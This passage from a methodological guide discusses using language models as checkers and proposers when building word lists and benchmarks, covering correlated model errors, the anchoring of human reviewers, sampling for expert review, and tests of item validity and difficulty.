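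Researchers often choose checkers from different companies to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with their probes. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The mixed pairs were at a disadvantage because two of the five families contributed only one model each, and those two models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With the first type, the reduction of about one point remained, but it was no longer clear among models of similar size. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to test the particular checkers on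 a sample of the project's own words than to rely on who made them.

Kohli's results support the same conclusion. The average correlation between models' errors was only 0.047 higher for models from the same company than for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each company was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel of nine.

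One reason may be that accurate models tend to fail on the same difficult items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. On average, 87% of the Colombian law models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

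Agreement on a particular wrong answer matters most for an answer key or for sorting words into several categories. When checkers only accept or reject a word, there is one way to be wrong, so it matters only whether they misjudge the same words. If a shared mistake gets into the answer key, tested models that make the same mistake will receive credit for it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, models less accurate than that one got inflated scores, especially those from the same company.

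Models also make similar errors in numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because the errors on each event are all measured from the same outcome. Even so, averaging several models' ratings of a word may correct much less error than averaging several people's ratings.

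Some evidence also suggests that the problem is growing. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared what models and people marked in texts. On their scale, agreement was about 0.04 between two human readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. A difference in procedure explains part of the gap between models and people. The newer models also agreed with readers more than the older ones did, but only as much as readers agreed with one another. The study covers a single, subjective task, but its result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that better models have more similar errors.

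### What agreement can show

Agreement between models is some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If equally accurate models had made independent errors, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would be expected to be wrong, instead of 9.1%. An expert who reviewed only the items without a unanimous answer would have read 68% of the set and seen about 90% of the panel's mistakes. That is better than reading a random 68%, but it would have missed the 29 errors on which all nine models agreed.

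Unanimity also becomes rarer as a panel grows. The 15 models in the Colombian study disagreed on about two thirds of the questions, partly because the weakest model got only 57.7% right. If one dissenting vote is enough to send a word to the expert, adding a weak model will mostly give the expert more work. Requiring at least two or three dissenting votes would help, though researchers should test the cut-off on a labelled sample.

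A single model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. Each participant put every question to a model 50 times. The more often a model repeated its main answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. In 77% of cases involving graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

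Some of this consistency came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1's main answer stayed the same in only 56% of cases. Checkers that choose among lettered categories could have the same problem, so shuffling the categories between runs is worthwhile.

In a small follow-up, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option for 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of the questions, in which case some of the shared "errors" were correct. Ding did find that stopping as soon as repeated answers agreed saved 60% of the requests without increasing the error rate, so agreement can show when further runs of the same model would waste money.

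More recent models show a similar gap between agreeing and being right. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions and classify why each student had gone wrong. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.755 to 0.781 against one another but only 0.524 to 0.597 against the final human labels.

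The models were not necessarily worse than people at this task. Agreement between the two human raters was 0.588 before they discussed their differences, and the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. But the models' agreement alone would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were. The models also tended to diagnose a problem when the excerpt didn't contain enough information, even though they could answer "not applicable". A "can't tell" option is still worth including when models check words, but they may use it less often than they should.

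The best evidence for cross-checking comes from *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026). Seven models extracted measurements from 18 scientific papers, and the researchers compared the results with a table that experts had published years earlier. In several places, almost all the models differed from the table. When the researchers checked the papers, they found that the errors were in the table, which contained an incorrect conversion factor, a wrong temperature and magnesium values attached to the wrong measurements.

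The models' agreement pointed to possible errors, and checking the original papers showed who was right. The same approach could find errors in a reference list or an answer key, where a dictionary can confirm them. Several models would probably have flagged "mentleman" and "adultor" in the gender list that Görge and colleagues used.

Near-unanimous disagreement with a key doesn't prove that the key is wrong, however. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten Colombian questions that at most one of the 15 models answered correctly. One had an obviously faulty option, "thirty percent (10%)", and another was ambiguous. Most of the others were hard for different reasons, such as a reference to a document the models hadn't received or a court ruling issued after their training. Changing the key to match the models would have made those items worse.

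In a second experiment, Romanov and colleagues had seven models decide whether ten papers met 23 reporting standards, such as stating the sample size. Each model answered every question five times. These results cover only the cases where two human reviewers agreed, which are probably the easier ones:

| Source of the answer | Match with the reviewers |
|---|---|
| One model, all five runs agree | 93.2% |
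| One model, four runs against one | 65.0% |
| One model, three runs against two | 55.2% |
| Majority of five runs of one model | 89.2% |
| Majority of three different models | 92.1% |
| Majority of five different models | 93.3% |

A three-to-two split was hardly more reliable than a coin toss, so it was a good reason to consult a person. Using different models also worked better than running one model repeatedly. Repeated runs share nearly all of a model's fixed misconceptions, so almost any second model adds something, even though mixing models from different companies had weak results. Going from three models to five added only 1.2 points.

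### When to stop adding checkers

Researchers can test whether another checker is worth adding by using words that an expert has already labelled. They could take 200 candidates the expert rejected, for instance during a pilot, and a similar number the expert accepted, then run the current checkers on both groups and note which bad words all of them accept. A new checker helps keep bad words out only if it rejects some of those words, and it should do so without rejecting many good ones.

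Suppose two checkers both accept 7 of the 200 bad words. A third checker is worth keeping if it rejects 5 of those 7 and hardly any good words. If it rejects only 1 of the 7, it adds almost nothing, however well it does on the other 193. These counts are only a rough guide, since 7 in 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 7%. The bad words should also resemble those in the real list, because a checker that rejects obvious misspellings may still accept "manager" as a male term.

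If the trial shows no clear gain, the money is better spent on a more accurate checker, clearer rules or more of the expert's time. For most word lists, two or three accurate checkers are probably enough. They can remove obvious errors and point the expert to doubtful words. But some bad words will pass every checker, and the expert can estimate how many only by reading a random sample of the words that all of them accepted.

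## Expert review of a list that models have already shaped

An expert who reviews a model-built list usually starts from words that models have proposed, ranked and filtered, so the work is mostly removing words. The reviewer for Görge and colleagues, for example, cut 324 gender pairs to 142. A reviewer can find many of the bad words by reading the list, but can't tell from it which good words are missing. The models' choices can also influence the reviewer's judgment of doubtful words.

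### Wrong words and missing words

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured the difference by planting errors in answer keys. They asked models to correct a proposed key for each of 240 groups of synonyms from WordNet. Some keys were intact, some had two wrong words added, and others had two right words removed.

| Reviewing model | Planted wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Additions to each intact key |
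|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more words, but it also added about five times as many to keys that needed none. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks. To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues ran a second test in which the reviewer saw 15 words and a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed words from 64% of the intact keys and added words to 54%. Subtracting those rates leaves a gain of 30 points for wrong words and 9 points for missing words, though the second gain could be due to chance.

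Even a perfect reviewer can only judge words that someone has named, and finding missing words is the proposer's task. A review that only removes words therefore can't improve coverage, and it lowers coverage whenever the reviewer removes a good word.

People may be better than models at noticing gaps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that check clinical notes against the consultation. They measured how often a model scored a faulty note below the intact version, where 0.5 is chance. Eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. But in an experiment they cite, doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. A doctor probably has a fair idea of what a text about one patient should contain, but it is much harder to know what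 a list of several hundred words should contain.

Fox and colleagues got better results when a model first listed the facts the note should contain and then looked for each one. One prompt of this kind flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones. The detection rate is still low, but the method suits word lists. Before opening a list of words for women, a reviewer could write down the groups it should cover, such as family members, titles and forms of address, with a few words for each.

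A program is a better solution when the inclusion rule is mechanical. Chen and colleagues compared lists using F1, a score that combines the share of correct words found with the share of listed words that are correct, where 1 is perfect. Three Qwen models scored 0.26 to 0.48 when they picked out the words that fit a rule, but the output of short programs they wrote to apply the rule scored 0.98 or higher. Allowing GPT-5.1 to reason before answering also raised its score from 0.67 to 0.98. Neither solution has an obvious equivalent for a rule like "refers only to women", which no program can check from a word's spelling.

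### How suggestions move a reviewer

People who see a plausible answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this experimentally in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccines, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

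A control group worked without suggestions. Each of the other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

The suggestions saved no time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but their results on built-in comprehension checks did not change significantly.

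The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing its suggestions and 81% to 87%, depending on the form, after seeing them. Marking the suggestions as AI output did not prevent the increase. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and on 38% when the form highlighted them.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Its largest gain was on "health education and support", where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's answers were identical in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in human labels. People who had seen the suggestions also applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 19 excerpts, compared with 4 in the control group, which would alter conclusions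 about why people got vaccinated.

A candidate list puts its reviewer in a similar position, because a model has suggested that every word on it belongs, even if the reviewer sees no verdict or score. If a list had 100 borderline words and the shift were as large as in this experiment, a reviewer would keep more than 80 of them instead of about 40. The real effect is probably smaller, because many words have clearer answers than these labels did. A model's suggestion is unlikely to change how a reviewer judges a misspelling, but it could easily determine whether they keep a word like "monk" on a list for Buddhism.

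Anchoring also weakens the usual check on reviewers, which is how often two of them agree. If both have seen the same model verdicts, they will agree more often whether or not the verdicts are right.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that domain experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. Evidence from medicine suggests that they do, but that wrong suggestions still often mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced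 ones. The staged trust and the high error rate may have made the effect larger than it would be in practice, but these were specialists doing their own job.

People also seem to rely on a system more when its output is hard to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education. A reviewer of rare words should therefore have a dictionary entry and a few example sentences for each word, preferably from human-written sources.

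### When reviewers side with the model

Protecting reviewers from a model's influence has a drawback if the model is right. The strongest case for letting a model influence them comes from *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025). In this Amazon study, four annotators labelled 973 pairs of concepts by whether one was essential to the other, as "verbal communication" is to "mentoring". They were unanimous on only 22%. They then discussed the rest, which took about 50 hours, and agreed on a final set of labels. Measured against that set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.97, while the annotators' first answers scored 0.68.

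The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the annotators gave their first answers before settling on a definition of "essential", whereas the model received instructions based on that definition and 200 worked examples with the final labels. The score also depends on which answer it describes, since the published table of the model's answers gives an F1 of 0.97 for "not required" but only 0.87 for the rarer answer, "required".

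The model's labels differed from the final labels on 16 of the 324 pairs in that table. Itoku and colleagues showed these pairs, with the model's reasons, to the annotators who had set the final labels, and the annotators agreed with the model's label every time. They took about a minute per pair, compared with four minutes in the original discussions.

The model may well have been right about most of the 16 cases. In each, it had rated the concept "always" or "usually" necessary, the two ratings on either side of the dividing line, where people easily make mistakes. But the annotators had read an argument for the model's answer and none for their own. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing a system's reasons doesn't reliably reduce over-reliance and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. A result of 16 out of 16 would be expected whether the model was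 right each time or its reasons were just persuasive. To tell which, the researchers could have shown an argument for each answer without saying where it came from, or included some cases where the model argued for an answer known to be wrong.

They also reopened only the disputed pairs. Any mistake that the model had picked up from the final labels stayed where it was.

If a model flags a word, that is still a good reason to look at it again. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), two people selecting papers for a review both overlooked a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and two models correctly flagged it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies speakers by what they say, annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgment, which also limits anchoring. The output revealed examples that people had missed, including an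 Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which belonged under the label for vegetarians.

### Which words the expert should see

Experts rarely have time to review every candidate, so a project has to choose where they spend it. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directed experts to the cases on which models disagreed. They were revising a codebook, which defines each label and when to use it, much like the inclusion rules for a word list. Their two experts, both education researchers, had written an early version for 30 kinds of remark that tutors make to students. Six models from six companies applied it to 6,595 remarks, and the team used the disagreements to get the experts' help in several ways. After each round, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a new codebook. The same six models then used every version to label 4,032 other remarks, whose labels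 the experts had already agreed on.

| What the experts did | Hours per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the early codebook | – | 53.4% |
| Nothing, while a model revised it alone | – | 53.1% |
| Edited a model's revisions | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Developed the codebook themselves over six months | About 300, for the whole project | 57.8% |

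In the most successful version, the experts saw neither the models' answers nor the label that had caused the dispute. Editing a model's draft, which is closest to how people usually review a word list, achieved almost nothing.

The gap between editing and labelling is probably somewhat exaggerated. Editing took only a third of the time and covered 12 labels, while the experts' own labelling led to changes in 24. The same two people did all the tasks in the same order, with labelling last, when they had the most practice. They had also spent six months on the material beforehand, and an expert new to the subject might need far longer than three hours.

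An expert can judge disputed words blind and write down the reason for each decision. Suppose the expert rejects "monk" for Buddhism because Christians have monks too. The project can then check "nun", "priest" and every other candidate for the same problem, so one judgment can correct several words, including some the models had agreed on.

Disagreement between checkers can't reveal an error they all share, so somebody also has to read the words that passed without dispute. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for every item that passed in *CROSSLEX*, a benchmark on how the same facts would be judged under Chinese, Californian and German law. One model wrote the questions, and three others had to agree on the answer and cite matching legal sources. Two legally trained reviewers then independently checked each item's answer, sources, wrong options, match between rule and country, and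 any borderline features, and could accept, revise or reject the item.

The finished set has 6,149 items, which means at least 12,298 separate reviews. At one minute each, that would take about 205 hours, and legal questions surely take longer. Yang and colleagues don't report how many items the reviewers revised or rejected, so readers can't tell how many errors had survived the models' consensus. That figure could help explain why, on the hardest of the three tasks, newer models from the three companies behind the checkers got only 30% to 44% of the items completely right, although the earlier models had supposedly agreed on all of them. The reviewers may have corrected many answers, or the checkers may have worked under easier conditions.

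The reviewers also never saw the items the checkers disagreed on, because those were sent back for rewriting or discarded. A word list filtered this way would again lose rare words that only one or two models recognize.

### How many words to read

For words that every checker accepted, a random sample is usually enough. If a share $p$ of these words is bad, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen words include no bad ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

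$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For samples of 50 or more, $3/n$ is a good approximation. The table also shows the limit if the reviewer finds one bad word.

| Words read | Highest plausible error rate, none bad | Highest plausible error rate, one bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A check of 20 entries, like the one Singh and colleagues made of their answer key, can rule out a very bad list but not a mediocre one. The sample has to be random, because the first 300 words alphabetically, or the 300 the model rated highest, could be much better or worse than the rest.

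Suppose a project has 1,000 candidate words, and the checkers all accept 700, all reject 120 and disagree about 180. The expert could read all 180 disputed words, a random 300 of the accepted ones and a random 50 of the rejected ones. At half a minute per word, these 530 words would take about four and a half hours. If none of the 300 is bad, there are probably no more than five bad words among the 700, or about 0.7%. This is slightly better than you would expect from the table, because the sample covers a large part of the group. The expert would read the 50 rejected words to look for good words that every checker turned down.

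If the expert instead finds nine bad words among the 300, about 21 of the 700 are probably bad. Before reading further, it is worth checking whether the nine have something in common. If they are all surnames, the expert can search the 700 for names, but if the mistakes are unrelated, there is reason to read all 700.

A random sample is less suitable for reviewing a list of terms to count, because one frequent word such as "manager" can determine the result. For such a list, the expert should read all the most frequent words and sample only the rest.

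These limits also assume that the expert recognises every bad word. If the expert catches only 80% of them, the error-rate limit for a clean sample of 300 rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Planted bad words can be used to estimate this catch rate.

### A procedure for the review

No study has tested a complete review procedure on word lists, but the findings above suggest the following steps:

1. Before seeing any candidates, each expert writes a short list of words that belong, covering every group in the inclusion rules.
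2. The project adds some known bad words to the words under review and shuffles everything.
3. Each expert works alone and marks every word "accept", "reject" or "can't tell", without seeing the models' verdicts, ratings or order. A short reason goes with every rejection and every doubtful case.
4. Only after these answers are final do the experts see where the models disagreed with them. They may change an answer if a dictionary or another outside source supports the change, and the project keeps both versions.
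5. The experts settle their remaining differences, add new rules where their reasons call for them, and apply these to the whole list.

The expert's short list gives a rough measure of coverage. If an expert writes 50 suitable words and 40 are among the candidates, the candidate list seems to cover about 80% of suitable words, though with only 50 words the figure could be anywhere from 66% to 90%. Experts also tend to think of familiar words first, so true coverage is probably lower. The ten missing words are more useful than this estimate. If six of them are titles, for example, the project can ask for more titles.

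As in a test of checkers, the planted words can come from candidates an expert rejected in a pilot, provided that a different expert does the main review. Experts should know that the list contains planted words but not which ones or how many. If an expert catches 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of 56% to 94%. That range is already wide, so 20 planted words is about the minimum. The project has to remove any planted words the expert accepted, or they will stay on the list as errors.

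Keeping the experts' answers from both before and after they see the models' verdicts makes it possible to check how much the models influenced the review. If an expert changes 30 answers and 29 of them move towards the models' verdicts, the written sources show whether the expert had good grounds or just gave in. The published record should also include the counts of accepted, rejected and changed words, so that readers of a benchmark like CrossLex could see how much the human review added.

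## Testing whether a model-built set is valid and hard enough

A list that has passed expert review can still make a poor benchmark, because expert review mostly checks whether the items and their answers are correct. The items should also measure the intended ability and distinguish between models. To check this, researchers have to test several models on the set and examine the results word by word, which also reveals some errors that the reviewers missed.

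### Difficulty and discrimination

Researchers usually express an item's difficulty as the share of models that answer it correctly, so a lower figure means a harder item. Discrimination is how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. A common measure is the correlation between the models' results on the item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and their scores on the other items. A negative value means models that score lower on the other items tend to do better on this one.

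In the following invented example, four models define five words. "Enervate" means to weaken, but the answer key wrongly gives "energise", a common misunderstanding.

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Share correct | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | none |
| allay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.82 |
| recondite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
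| gasconade | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.33 |
| enervate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | −0.26 |

The answer key for "enervate" is wrong, and only model C, which makes the same mistake, gets credit for the word. Only the strongest model gets "gasconade" right, so the two words look equally hard. The wrong key also hides a difference between models B and C, which tie at three words each. Without "enervate", B leads C by three to two, and the discrimination of "recondite" rises to 0.71.

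Four models are far too few in practice, since a single answer can change these values a lot. The number of words matters too. Suppose one model is right and another wrong on 30 words of a 200-word list, and the reverse is true of 15. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. On a 50-word list, the same proportions would give a split of about 8 to 4, and equally good models would produce one at least that uneven 39% of the time. Words that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them.

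### Sets that are hard because they are faulty

Errors in the answer key make a set look harder but less useful for telling models apart. Suppose 10% of the answers in the key are wrong and no model gives any of those wrong answers. A model that knows 95% of the words will score 85.5%, and one that knows 80% will score 72%, so the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 13.5. It shrinks further if the weaker model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key.

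In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in model-written sets. Six models wrote questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts, and two more contributed to one of the nine sets. Automatic checks and a judge model then removed items that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer or broke the rules, leaving 14,893 of 16,669. A panel of 10 to 12 models answered the items.

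| Model that wrote the items | Broken items | Mean discrimination of the rest | Items with negative discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% |

Mean discrimination tended to be lower when the share of broken items was higher (a correlation of −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many sets look hard because their questions are ambiguous or their answers unreliable. The discrimination figures cover only items that passed the checks, so a model that writes many broken items probably also writes faulty ones that the checks miss.

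With only six models, though, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. It also depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, and without that model it falls to about −0.15. Two people read 146 of the items, and at least one found a fatal flaw in only five (3.4%). The automatic checks may therefore have rejected some usable items, although the readers may also have missed some flaws.

Models that answered questions well were not always good at writing them. The rank correlation between the two abilities was about 0.37, again based on very few models. The best model for writing questions also varied by subject. Qwen3-Next's questions had the lowest discrimination overall, but its computer science questions in Chinese had the highest (0.434). This is another reason to choose a proposer by a short trial rather than a general leaderboard.

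Negative discrimination, where a weak model solves a question more often than a strong one, is useful for finding faults. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that in such cases the listed answer is often plausible but wrong. It describes a filter that kept a question only if the strong model solved it at least 12.5 percentage points more often than the weak one, or if the weak one never solved it. The second condition also keeps questions that neither model can solve. Their listed answers may be wrong too, so words that no model gets right also need checking.

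*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea. Item response theory estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty together, which makes it possible to flag items whose results don't fit. The method flagged about 4% of items as probably having the wrong answer in GPQA Diamond, a science test that experts wrote and checked, and 15% in one set of comparisons between chat answers.

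Researchers should check each flagged word in a dictionary or with an expert. Deleting every flagged word automatically would also remove valid words that contradict the current ranking, such as regional terms that only a weaker model gets right.

### Correct items that are too easy

Model-written items can also be correct but too easy, as Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (understanding negation) and DROP (reasoning about quantities), from the same kind of Wikipedia passages that people had used for the originals.

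The instructions written for human workers gave poor results, so the researchers developed new prompts over several rounds. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions per passage, then filtered them in response to further prompts. The model also edited CondaQA passages, for example to change what a sentence negates. One researcher judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid under the original rules.

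Sixteen language researchers then compared human and model work without knowing which was which. They judged 64.5% of the model's CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human ones. For DROP questions, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. On validity alone, the model's questions seemed at least as good as the originals.

For the difficulty test, Gill and colleagues kept only valid questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. They then tested five models on both versions. In the middle columns below, a CondaQA question counts only if the model answered it correctly for all four versions of its passage. DROP scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

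| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | All four passages, human | All four passages, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

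Every model did better on individual generated questions, and the ranking of the models changed. On the stricter CondaQA measure, Llama fell from first to last, but this could be due to chance because there were only 44 generated groups of passages.

The large gaps on DROP are less convincing than they look because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 other questions from the original test, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. The CondaQA sample was more typical, so its smaller gaps are better evidence that generated items were easier.

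Gill and colleagues suspect that the prompts and filters that made the questions valid may also have made them easier. Word lists could have a similar problem, because a proposer that must avoid every doubtful case may suggest mainly well-known words. Both models that Davies tested already gave words that were much more common than he had requested.

### Shortcuts to the right answer

A correct, hard item may still measure the wrong thing if a model can answer it without the ability being tested. One way to detect this is to remove the part of the item that should be essential and see whether models still answer correctly.

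In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options from 11,990 multiple-choice questions that a Ukrainian state commission had written for candidate judges. Without seeing the questions, the model chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For 11.8% of the questions, it was right in all eight trials, each with the four options in random order. Researchers could hide the target word in a synonym test in the same way. If models still score well above 25%, the wrong options are probably too easy to recognise.

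A model's preference for one answer position can make its score misleading. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on a filtered set of these questions without seeing them, but only because it chose option A 92% of the time and A was correct slightly more often than the other options. Shuffling the options or placing the right answer in each position equally often removes this effect.

Generated text can give away the answers to a test. For *SHELF*, a test of library classification, Bommarito (2026) had 25 models write 62,899 short documents on assigned subjects. The subject's name appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of them, compared with 6.1% of human-written passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of free books. Deleting label words from each document lowered classification scores by an average of 3.4 points, while deleting the same number of random words made almost no difference. A word-puzzle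 clue that contains part of its answer would similarly make the puzzle easier.

### Whether the set ranks models as a human-made one does

Some model-built sets rank models in much the same order as human-made sets. The example closest to a word list comes from *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025). The researchers gave 20 keywords from artificial intelligence research to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote unfinished sentences that a technical term would complete. They also collected 281 similar items from a textbook by hand. Six small models' results on the two sets had a correlation of 0.91.

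With six models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. A program that took sentences and terms from research papers, without using a language model, reached a correlation of 0.99. So for technical vocabulary, extracting words from good texts may work as well as asking a model for them.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, used more models and 12 existing collections of questions. Several models wrote new questions from the same passages. The tested models ranked in much the same order on the combined set of new multiple-choice questions as on the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation was only 0.61 for questions without answer options.

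The better multiple-choice result may come partly from how the researchers prepared the human questions. A model had rewritten most of them and supplied their wrong options, so the human and model-built multiple-choice sets were more alike than they would otherwise have been.

The result also depended on which model wrote the questions. For multiple choice, the correlation ranged from 0.25 when Llama 3.2-3B wrote the questions to 0.92 when Llama 4 Maverick did. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that very long questions give away too much. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b wrote questions from textbooks to match six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test. The rank correlation was 0.83. The researchers read 120 of these questions and found faults in nine. At that rate, even a model with perfect knowledge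 could lose about 7.5 points.

Bommarito compared 24 models that turn texts into vectors on the library documents and on two human-made collections, Project Gutenberg passages and library catalogue records. When the task was to identify a document's subject, the models' ranking on the library documents had a rank correlation of 0.870 with their ranking on the Gutenberg passages and 0.765 with their ranking on the catalogue records. The rankings on the two human-made collections correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.958, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

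A simple classifier trained on the generated documents scored 0.88 on other generated documents but 0.32 on the Gutenberg passages. Classifiers trained and tested within the human-made collections reached only 0.51 and 0.56, so the generated documents were much easier to classify.

A matching ranking is weak evidence that two sets have the same content, because models that are better overall tend to do better on many different tests. For example, the 24 models in Bommarito's data also sorted the same documents into 133 types, such as sermons and maps. This was much harder, with a best score of 0.26 compared with 0.89 for subjects. Yet the models ranked similarly on both tasks, with a correlation of 0.815. That is higher than the correlation between the generated documents and the catalogue records on the same task.

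A word list that covers only literary vocabulary could rank models in nearly the same order as one that covers the whole language. Researchers can control for this by comparing both lists with an unrelated test. If scores on a new vocabulary list correlate with scores on an expert list at 0.90, but arithmetic scores correlate with the expert list at 0.88, the first correlation is weak evidence that the new list measures vocabulary. Using models of similar overall strength makes the comparison more demanding. Researchers also need to compare the words on each list, for example by subject and frequency, and check whether models have the same strengths and weaknesses within each group.

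### Dropping the items that a model gets right

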